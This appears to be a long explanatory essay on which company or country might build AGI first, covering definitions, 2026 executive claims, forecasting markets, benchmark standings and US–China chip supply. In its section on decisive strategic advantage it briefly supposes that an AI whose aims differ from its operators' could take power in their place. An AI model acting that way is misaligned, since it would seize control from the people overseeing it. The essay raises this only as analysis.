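# Who will build artificial general intelligence first, and whether a lead of months or years would be decisive

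## What it means to build AGI first and to hold a decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some politicians now describe this as a race between nations. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in development because China would not pause. He said "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead, Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

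Who will build AGI first is a separate question from how much being first would matter. A lead of months or years might give its holder lasting power over everyone else, or rivals might catch up before the lead mattered. Any answer depends on what counts as AGI and what counts as a decisive lead, and people in the field disagree about both.

### The contenders

The companies below build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since early 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse Spark models.

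The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; Moonshot, a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi models; and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group that develops Qwen. All three make many of their models "open-weight", meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

The American companies follow one another closely. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their models in the week OpenAI released Astra, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

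### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). This definition depends on how well a system does paid work, regardless of how it works internally. It doesn't specify whether physical work counts. OpenAI also uses a looser definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans (cited in Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). A model that reasons better than most people but is too unreliable to work unsupervised could meet the looser definition but not the charter's.

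*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems against skilled adults on several levels instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the top tenth, a "virtuoso" the top hundredth, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The level below "competent" is "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, and the paper places the chatbots of 2023 there. It grades narrow and general systems separately, so a superhuman chess program does not count towards AGI. Fortune (2024) contrasted these levels with OpenAI's five-tier scale, which includes a tier for AI that does the work of an organisation. DeepMind's scale has no equivalent level.

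In March 2026 a DeepMind team split cognition into ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, to compare models with ordinary people on each. The team included Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI in the early 2000s. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the team found that current models were ahead of most people in mathematics and factual recall, but behind in learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations.

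Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works on its own for hours, days or weeks with the tools a remote employee would have, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Running that many copies makes computing capacity, or compute, part of the definition. A developer with an equally intelligent model but a tenth of the chips could run far fewer copies. Amodei expects such a system in late 2026 or early 2027, a firmer timetable than Huxiu found from any other laboratory head.

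François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a task that nobody has taught it.

The choice among these definitions changes who is ahead, as a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 shows. In ARC-AGI-3, a test built on Chollet's idea, a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, so OpenAI had a good claim to be first on learning efficiency. But OpenAI's contract with its investor Microsoft once defined AGI as a system able to generate profits of around $100 billion. Anthropic looked the stronger candidate by that measure, because 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology report, described it as profitable and OpenAI as still losing money. No company had reached AGI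 as measured by DeepMind's ten abilities.

The Microsoft contract also gave the term AGI legal force for a time. If OpenAI's board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to whatever OpenAI built afterwards. In October 2025 the two companies added a panel of independent experts to check any such declaration. In April 2026 they replaced this trigger with fixed dates, so declaring AGI no longer has any adverse consequence for OpenAI under the contract. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and its share of revenue to 2030. Huxiu, which sets out this history, declines to infer a motive from it.

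### The claims of August and September 2026

Within two weeks at the end of summer 2026, four executives said that AGI had arrived or was close. Two of the claims come from interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), which TIME published on 26 August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system that deserved the name by the end of the year. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI.

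On the same day, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that the industry had already achieved AGI for many tasks, according to 新智元. But he called the debate "kind of senseless" and proposed useful, profitable work as the real test, PYMNTS reports in *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (2026).

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the press briefing for Astra on 3 September. He told reporters "I think we're there", left readers to decide for themselves, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later, Huang called Astra the arrival of AGI. It was his second such declaration of the year. The first, in March, relied on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, as TechSpot recalled in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

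None of this settled the matter, partly because the claims were so loose. Horne noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI as a company did not call Astra AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). It is hard to see what evidence could count against such a claim. Huang's claim is easier to check but much weaker, because software has outdone people at many tasks for decades and the dispute is over the word "general".

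The speakers also had a commercial interest in their claims. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, which Huang mentioned while praising the model. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares by 2027, and 新智元 regards AGI by year's end as central to its pitch to investors. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, though they don't make the claims false.

That evidence was patchy. Nearly all the favourable demonstrations came from people with early access to Astra or a partnership with OpenAI, Huxiu observes, and the test results were less favourable. Astra could handle tasks of about 12 hours on its own at a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks at an 80% success rate. Its score on one set of problems varied by up to 37 percentage points depending on the interface.

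Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on the label "proto-AGI" because the public evidence showed neither superiority at most economically valuable work nor open-ended invention. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which weakened the objection about invention. The objection about economic work is harder to answer, because a proof does not show superiority at most such work.

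Huxiu argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it has not, because its arrival would end the argument. This seems wrong, since people with incompatible definitions can keep disagreeing whatever machines can do.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the speed of takeoff

A company could be the first to build AGI by any of these definitions and gain little from it. The usual term for a decisive lead comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

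A decisive strategic advantage is a high bar, because its holder must be able to prevail over all the others even if they combine. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, illustrates this with chess's Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means roughly a 90% chance of winning. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) roughly estimates that Germany stood about 400 points above Poland in 1939, but that the Axis powers together stood some 300 points below the rest of the world combined in 1941. Germany could therefore defeat a neighbour easily but was far from having a decisive strategic advantage.

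The term describes an ability, which its holder may choose not to use. Kokotajlo imagines a project that could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. If a project's AI does not share the aims of the people who run the project, the AI may be in a position to dominate instead of them.

Bostrom linked the chance of such an advantage to the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The faster the takeoff, the more likely one project is to complete it before the next begins, so a short lead could become decisive. Much of the later debate uses a narrower range, in which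 "fast" means days to months and "slow" means years.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replaced these durations with an economic test in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3%, closer to the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years.

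Under Christiano's test, a takeoff would be slow if, for example, world output doubled over four years and then doubled again in the next year. It would be fast if output grew by about 3% a year and then suddenly doubled in one year. Rivals and governments would have several years of extraordinary growth in which to respond before the largest jump in a slow takeoff, but almost no economic warning in a fast one.

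### Leads in time, capability gaps and unreleased models

A lead is the time between one developer reaching a given capability and the next developer reaching it. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union did so in 1949, a lead of four years. A capability gap is the difference between what two developers have on the same date. In 1947, the gap was that only the United States had a bomb.

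A lead of a given length in time can mean a small or a very large gap in capability. If the leader's capability at time t is C(t) and the follower travels the same path L years behind, the gap is C(t) − C(t − L). If progress accelerates while L stays fixed, the gap widens. For example, if research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. How much AI has sped up AI research is disputed.

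Kokotajlo applies this conversion to military history, arguing that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Christiano expects a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. At that speed, 30 years shrink to between three years and about four months, so a lead of ordinary length might be decisive even in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo offers this as an analogy and disclaims expertise in history. The analogy also depends on usable power keeping pace with invention, but factories and weapons take time to build however quickly someone designs them.

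Outsiders can also compare only the models they can see. OpenAI's stronger model had already produced its Millennium Prize proof while the public was still getting access to Astra. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after judging that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI then restricted the most powerful of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Companies may also withhold models for tactical reasons. In August 2026, 新智元 passed on speculation that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back finished models because whichever company released first would be overtaken by the other within days.

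Public releases can therefore overstate a lead or hide one. A company that releases promptly may look ahead of a cautious rival with better models in-house, and two companies that seem level may have unreleased models that differ widely in ability. Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 was about an internal system, so the first system that OpenAI considers AGI could work for months, perhaps on designing its successor, before any competitor knew it existed.

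## Forecasts of which company and which country will be first

Forecasters give no company a better-than-even chance of building AGI first. Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads with about a third of the probability on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates into one forecast. Forecasters are much more confident about the country, giving American companies a combined probability of more than 80%. But few people have made these forecasts, and many of the questions are loosely worded. The companies' current standings and chip supplies are at least as informative.

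### Forecasts of the first company

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* opened in August 2025 and drew 61 forecasters. By June 2026 it had 78, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the forecasts.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 34.6% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 17.7% | 26.4% |
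| All others | 26.0% | 25.6% | 18.9% |

Forecasters raised Anthropic's chances of being first mainly by lowering those of companies outside the top three. Their estimates for Alphabet and OpenAI stayed about the same.

Manifold is a prediction market site that uses play money. Traders buy shares that pay out if an answer proves correct, so the price of a share serves as a probability. In November 2025, the 60 traders in Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* favoured OpenAI and its investor Microsoft at 29%, ahead of Google at 24%, Anthropic at 12% and xAI at 10%. Late that year, however, The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two other Manifold markets.

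In 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a for-profit corporation an 87% chance of building AGI first and a government project 11%, although their median forecast was that a Manhattan- or Apollo-style AGI project would launch in early 2028. In October 2024, on a question by the Metaculus user MaxR, forecasters gave universities a 4% chance.

In 2026, a Manifold market with 88 traders put the chance that AGI will be developed by a company that mainly sells access to a model over an API (application programming interface) at 67%. An API lets customers' software call a model over the internet for a fee. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models this way. A company that kept its best system for its own use, or put it only into its own products, might not count.

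The first company to build AGI may not exist yet. Forty-one Metaculus forecasters put about even odds on at least two new developers becoming leading labs before 2030, each within two years of its founding. This is a reason to doubt that today's three favourites are the only contenders, though it does not make any of the newcomers likely to be first.

Forecasters think it unlikely that any company will turn AGI into lasting dominance. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) stood at 3% in July 2025, with 58 forecasters, and at 5% in June 2026, with 78. In October 2024, with only 32 forecasters, the median was 7% but the mean was 14.1%. The much higher mean implies that a minority thought dominance much more likely than the rest did. A companion question, on whether an AI company would hold military power five years after AGI, also stood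 at 5% in June 2026.

### Participation, wording and time horizons

These forecasts come from small groups. About 1,900 people on Metaculus have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive, but by the latest count in 2026 only 98 had forecast who would build it. Questions with a near deadline draw more interest. By November 2025, 371 people had answered RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024), also on Metaculus, and put the chance at 1%. No major lab made that claim, and the result now counts towards those forecasters' track records, but nobody has a track record on who builds AGI first because it can happen only once.

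The wording of Manifold's market on API companies is also unclear. It defines AGI as a single model that can solve any "human-complete" task. One trader searched for that term and found a passing mention in an online post and a blog entry from 2016. Traders also disagree about whether Google qualifies. The question seems to exclude it because its main product is search, but the rules name Google Gemini as an example of a company that counts. The rules exclude X, Musk's social network, but one trader pointed out that it has since begun selling access to Grok. Google is the favourite in other forecasts, so the market's 67% price is hard to interpret until its creator decides whether Google counts.

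The Manifold market on who will reveal human-level AGI has much more careful rules. An AI qualifies if it performs at least as well as human professionals in 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, up to the median salary for each job. A widespread consensus among AI researchers that AGI has arrived overrides this test. If nobody has qualified by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. The price therefore mixes the chance of building AGI first with the chance of being ahead at the end of 2029. Because the AGI must be revealed, if OpenAI built it and kept it internal, as Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 would allow, a rival that announced a similar system later would win.

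Announcements are easier to date but can also be disputed. In May 2026, the 11 traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* put the chance of officially announcing AGI before 2027 at 14% each for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and 12% for Google DeepMind. It is debatable whether Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing four months later count as an official announcement.

The questions' closing dates also weaken the forecasts. Metaculus's question on the first developer stays open until the end of 2075, so forecasters may wait decades to learn the result and have little reason to keep their estimates up to date. Metaculus plans to close its question about a dominant company on 1 January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the start of 2031 for five years to pass before then. The median date on the same site for the first general AI system was November 2030, so by these forecasts there is an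 almost 50% chance that the question will close too early.

Expert panels have said more about when AGI will arrive than about who will build it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

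A forecast of who will be first should depend on whether AGI is expected around 2030 or 2050. In 2002, 24 years before 2026, Google was a young search company, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Metaculus forecasters give three existing companies an 81% chance of being first, which makes sense only if AGI is fairly close. Anyone who expects AGI around 2050 should give much more weight to unknown companies.

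### The field in 2017 and 2020

The field of AGI projects can change quickly. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) searched published sources and found 45 active projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72 in 37 countries. The wider search also raised the count for 2017 to 70, of which 13 had gone inactive by 2020.

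Fitzgerald and colleagues measured the size of projects in 2020 by full-time staff. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, the last two of which were academic efforts in Lausanne, Switzerland. Measuring by staff made large neuroscience projects look like leading candidates, but of the four, only DeepMind and OpenAI are still contenders in 2026. This was not a failed forecast, because Fitzgerald and colleagues did not rank the projects by likelihood of success.

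More importantly, the list is missing four of the contenders of 2026, because they did not exist when Fitzgerald and colleagues finished collecting their data in September 2020. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023.

The surveys were a better guide to the type and location of the developers. About half of the projects in 2020 belonged to private corporations. Almost half were in the United States, and five were in China. Only nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through funding for basic research, and there were no large government projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. But they searched mainly in English, so they may have missed projects in China.

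### Standings in 2026

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held first place on it at some point in 2026.

| 2026 | First place | Next |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 50 | Claude Opus 4.5, 49; Gemini 3 Pro, 48 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 |
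| July | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59; Kimi K3, 57 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 53 each | Claude Opus 5, 51 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The January results come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the February results from its article *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Scores from different months are not always comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July but 50 in September, after it changed the index.

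Leads on this index have been small and short. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a week in July when SpaceX's AI arm, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released new models. Claude Fable 5 had been first since 9 June, and its lead shrank from four points to one. The number of companies with a model above 50 on the index rose from two in early June to six by mid-July. The leader also depended on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 80 points to 77 on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own.

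Anthropic has the best record on the general index since June, having held or shared first place in each of the later months in the table. Google was not among the six companies above 50 in July, yet forecasters had made its parent company the favourite a month earlier. Their choice may still be sound, because Google designs its own AI chips and has a very profitable business to pay for them, and those advantages could outlast many changes of first place before 2030. Its Gemini 4 models also brought it back into contention in the autumn. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis reported that Google was speeding up its releases, and that Gemini 4 Neon was slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task.

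Still, the index is only a rough guide to progress towards AGI. Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the index has limitations and may not suit every use. The index covers only models that the firm can test, so it misses those that companies keep in-house.

Even precise questions about the near future leave a lot of doubt. In *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters who would lead the text rankings of LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, at a set hour on 13 November 2026, with a rule for breaking ties. Early in 2026 the crowd gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 13%, and Google's share had dropped by 12 points in a month. The crowd had no clear favourite for a chatbot ranking only months away, so forecasts of which company will build AGI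 first deserve even less confidence.

### Forecasts of the first country

The company forecasts imply that the United States will probably be first. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 81% chance that Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI would be first, which leaves at most 19% for everyone else, including China. In November 2025, Manifold traders also gave American companies 81%, a total that includes xAI and Meta. They gave 10% to companies not listed as options, such as the Chinese developers, and 9% to governments.

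Questions that name the countries directly are less useful. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* had three traders and a price of 60%. It resolves "yes" if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so the price doesn't indicate which would be first. Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* pays out on the first state in which AI causes transformative economic growth for at least one quarter. A country could meet that condition first without having built AGI, by deploying someone else's system faster.

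An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, put 70% on the statement that the United States was much more likely than China to create transformative AI first. The 70% could be the chance that the United States would be first or the writer's confidence that it was more likely to be first, and these can differ a lot. The writer conceded the ambiguity when a reader asked which was meant.

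Even if it were clear which company built AGI first, it might not be clear which country did. Google owns DeepMind, but Fitzgerald and colleagues listed it as a London project. If DeepMind's London staff built the first AGI on American computers, Britain and the United States could both claim to be first. An American company would control the AGI, which probably matters more for the balance of power than where it was built.

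### The case for China

China has nearly erased the American lead in AI with much less private investment, according to Stanford University's summary of its annual AI Index. Wilkins reports in Futurism that, by the index's figures, private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in the United States in the latest year, 21 times the $12.4 billion invested in China.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, three points behind Claude Fable 5. It cost $0.94 per task, against $2.75 for Claude. A model from Z AI, another Chinese developer, also scored above 50.

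Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping China behind, says Chinese laboratories also have world-class talent, cheap and abundant energy and plenty of data. It adds that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, money that the comparison of private investment leaves out. The fund manager Aberdeen Investments thinks the Chinese state is better able than American companies to provide cheap electricity, because American politics could limit the power supply for data centres there.

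Near-parity between Chinese and American models is weaker evidence that China will be first than it seems. Anthropic attributes much of it to loopholes in American export controls and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so its account is not neutral. But if distillation does explain much of the near-parity, a Chinese developer would still need to make its own advances to pass the leader, because distillation depends on a better model already existing.

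State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes testing this by whether a Chinese model reaches first place on a major ranking and stays there long enough to change perceptions. Kimi K3 came close when it placed third, but by September no Chinese model was among the six highest scores that Artificial Analysis reported.

### China's shortage of computing power

Compute is the main reason to expect the United States to be first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's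 estimates, the figure reaches only 6%.

Anthropic cites a similar estimate of 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It comes from comparing the two companies' published plans, while Epoch calculated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. The 2026 figure is more credible because the two methods gave nearly the same result.

The shortage of memory limits Huawei most. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Half will use slower memory, and most of the rest will depend on a foreign stockpile that Epoch expects to run out during the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028 would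 raise it to only about 11%. Cheap electricity does not help much when Huawei can make so few chips.

Better Chinese memory chips would not close the gap by themselves. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of processing circuits, but its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

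The gap is also visible in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That was about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 held nearly 1.2 million. Epoch projects that Horinger will hold 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

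The 4% figure exaggerates China's disadvantage because it compares two companies' production in a single year. Chinese developers also use other suppliers' chips and Nvidia chips from earlier years. A study that Anthropic cites puts the American advantage over China's whole AI sector at about 11 to 1, but only if Washington tightens its controls.

Comparisons of processing speed also overstate Nvidia's advantage for some work. Under Epoch AI's price assumptions, the latest Huawei and Nvidia chips move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, which matters when a model is generating text. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring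 Western chips when they can get them.

China could still achieve a breakthrough with an 11-to-1 disadvantage in compute, because it could concentrate its compute on one project while American companies divide theirs among competing laboratories and paying customers. But developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Anthropic argues that extra compute therefore produces better algorithms as well as bigger models, and that this effect will strengthen as AI does more of the research. If so, China's chip shortage would also limit its ability to compensate with better methods. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described growing caution in China about overtaking the United States, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge".

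Both governments could change the balance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Beijing has so far put its own chip industry first. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Regulators also require that H200 chips sold to Chinese customers stay inside China. The two rules leave almost no legal use for the chips, and Nvidia expects no data-centre revenue from China.

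### Competition for adoption and cost

China may not be trying as hard as the United States to build AGI first. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting on the most advanced models, while China is betting on wide use, scale and AI in physical systems such as machines. Aberdeen Investments draws a similar contrast between American companies that aim for AGI and China's "AI+" strategy, which applies existing tools to its huge manufacturing sector.

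This describes government policy better than it describes the laboratories. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to build frontier models, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 came within three points of the best public model. Adoption can also help fund work on AGI, because a cheap model that many people use brings in revenue for the next one. But chips are scarce, and a chip that is serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time, so a push for adoption leaves less compute for building AGI.

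How much China would lose by coming second depends on whether widespread use of AI matters more than having the most capable models. Anthropic accepts that faster adoption and cheap exports could outweigh having less intelligent models, but it ranks intelligence as the most important part of the competition because better models attract more users. It says businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed American ones. It also says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. Fewer open-weight releases would take away one of the main attractions of Chinese AI for foreign users.

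## Whether a fast-moving company outpaces large firms and governments

Forecasters expect a company to build AGI first but disagree about which one. Many people in the industry think that a young company can beat a larger and richer one because it makes decisions faster, and that either can beat a government. Events since 2017 support this only in part. Young companies have twice pulled ahead of Google, and Google has caught up both times but not stayed ahead. The US government has not tried to build AGI itself, but it has begun to put pressure on the companies that might.

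### The argument for speed

A young company needs fewer approvals before it trains or releases a model. It has less to lose, so it can take risks that a firm with billions of customers would refuse. It can put most of its best researchers on a single model, and it has no older business that a new product might damage. These advantages shorten the time between one model and the next. If each model helps to build its successor, the time saved adds up, because the company starts each new model earlier.

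Suppose two companies each need four months to develop a model, but one of them also spends two months on approvals each time. The faster company finishes its fourth model after 16 months and the slower one after 24, so approvals put the slower company eight months behind. By month 24, the faster company has finished its sixth model.

Much of the evidence comes from Google, whose staff have told reporters what slows them down. Four people blamed its bureaucracy for releases that came more slowly than its rivals', according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (The Star, 2026) reports that at least five parts of the company were promoting AI coding in different ways in April 2026, and that customers had to choose among half a dozen products. Some engineers believed humans should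 still write important code, according to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google neglected coding agents while it rushed to defend its search engine against ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026).

Falling behind in coding may have been especially damaging. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told The Star that whichever company wins at coding one year gets the data it needs to have the best model the next. Deepti Srivastava, another former executive, said, "Speed is your only moat." Both now work at start-ups, so they have an incentive to believe this.

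However, delays add up only if the next model has to wait for them. A firm that starts training its next model while managers are still approving the last one loses two months in total, not eight. The most harmful delays are therefore those that hold up research. Google had some of these too. It barred most employees from using rival coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and engineers who turned to Google's own tools often found too little computing capacity to run them.

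### The argument for size

Large organisations have money, chips and data, which can make up for slow decisions. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). In the example above, the slower company would catch up at month 24 if extra compute made the improvement from each of its four models 1.5 times as large as that from each of its rival's six.

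Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026, argues that Google stays competitive because it designs its own chips, builds its own data centres and puts its models into its own products (reported in 羅, 2026, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*). Through those products, Google can also reach billions of people without first winning them as customers.

Compute may matter even more once AI does much of the research, because progress would then depend less on how fast a laboratory's staff work and more on how many copies of its best model it can run. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains.

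But faster research would also make slow approvals more damaging. If AI cut the time needed to develop a model from four months to one, while approvals still took two, approvals would take twice as long as development.

| | Four months to develop a model | One month to develop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast company finishes its fourth model | Month 16 | Month 4 |
| Large firm finishes its fourth model | Month 24 | Month 12 |
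| Fast company's lead | 8 months | 8 months |
| Models the fast company has finished by then | 6 | 12 |

The lead is still eight months, but the large firm is now eight models behind instead of two. A large firm would need both its extra compute and much faster decision-making.

A large firm may also not use all its chips to build AGI. Google, for example, sells some to its competitors. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), of the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, estimate in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that more than 20% of the AI chips Google ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. They believe Google's cloud division won an internal fight with DeepMind over who gets the rest. A firm's older business can therefore hold back its AI research even while paying for it.

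Other large firms have backed young companies instead of trying to beat them. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they can accept others leading at the frontier, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Both companies have large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Large firms have less of a financial advantage than they once did. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more in the third quarter than its operations brought in. OpenAI and Anthropic are also becoming more cautious. Siegler reports that both have held back models over safety concerns, so they now have to wait for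 approvals of their own.

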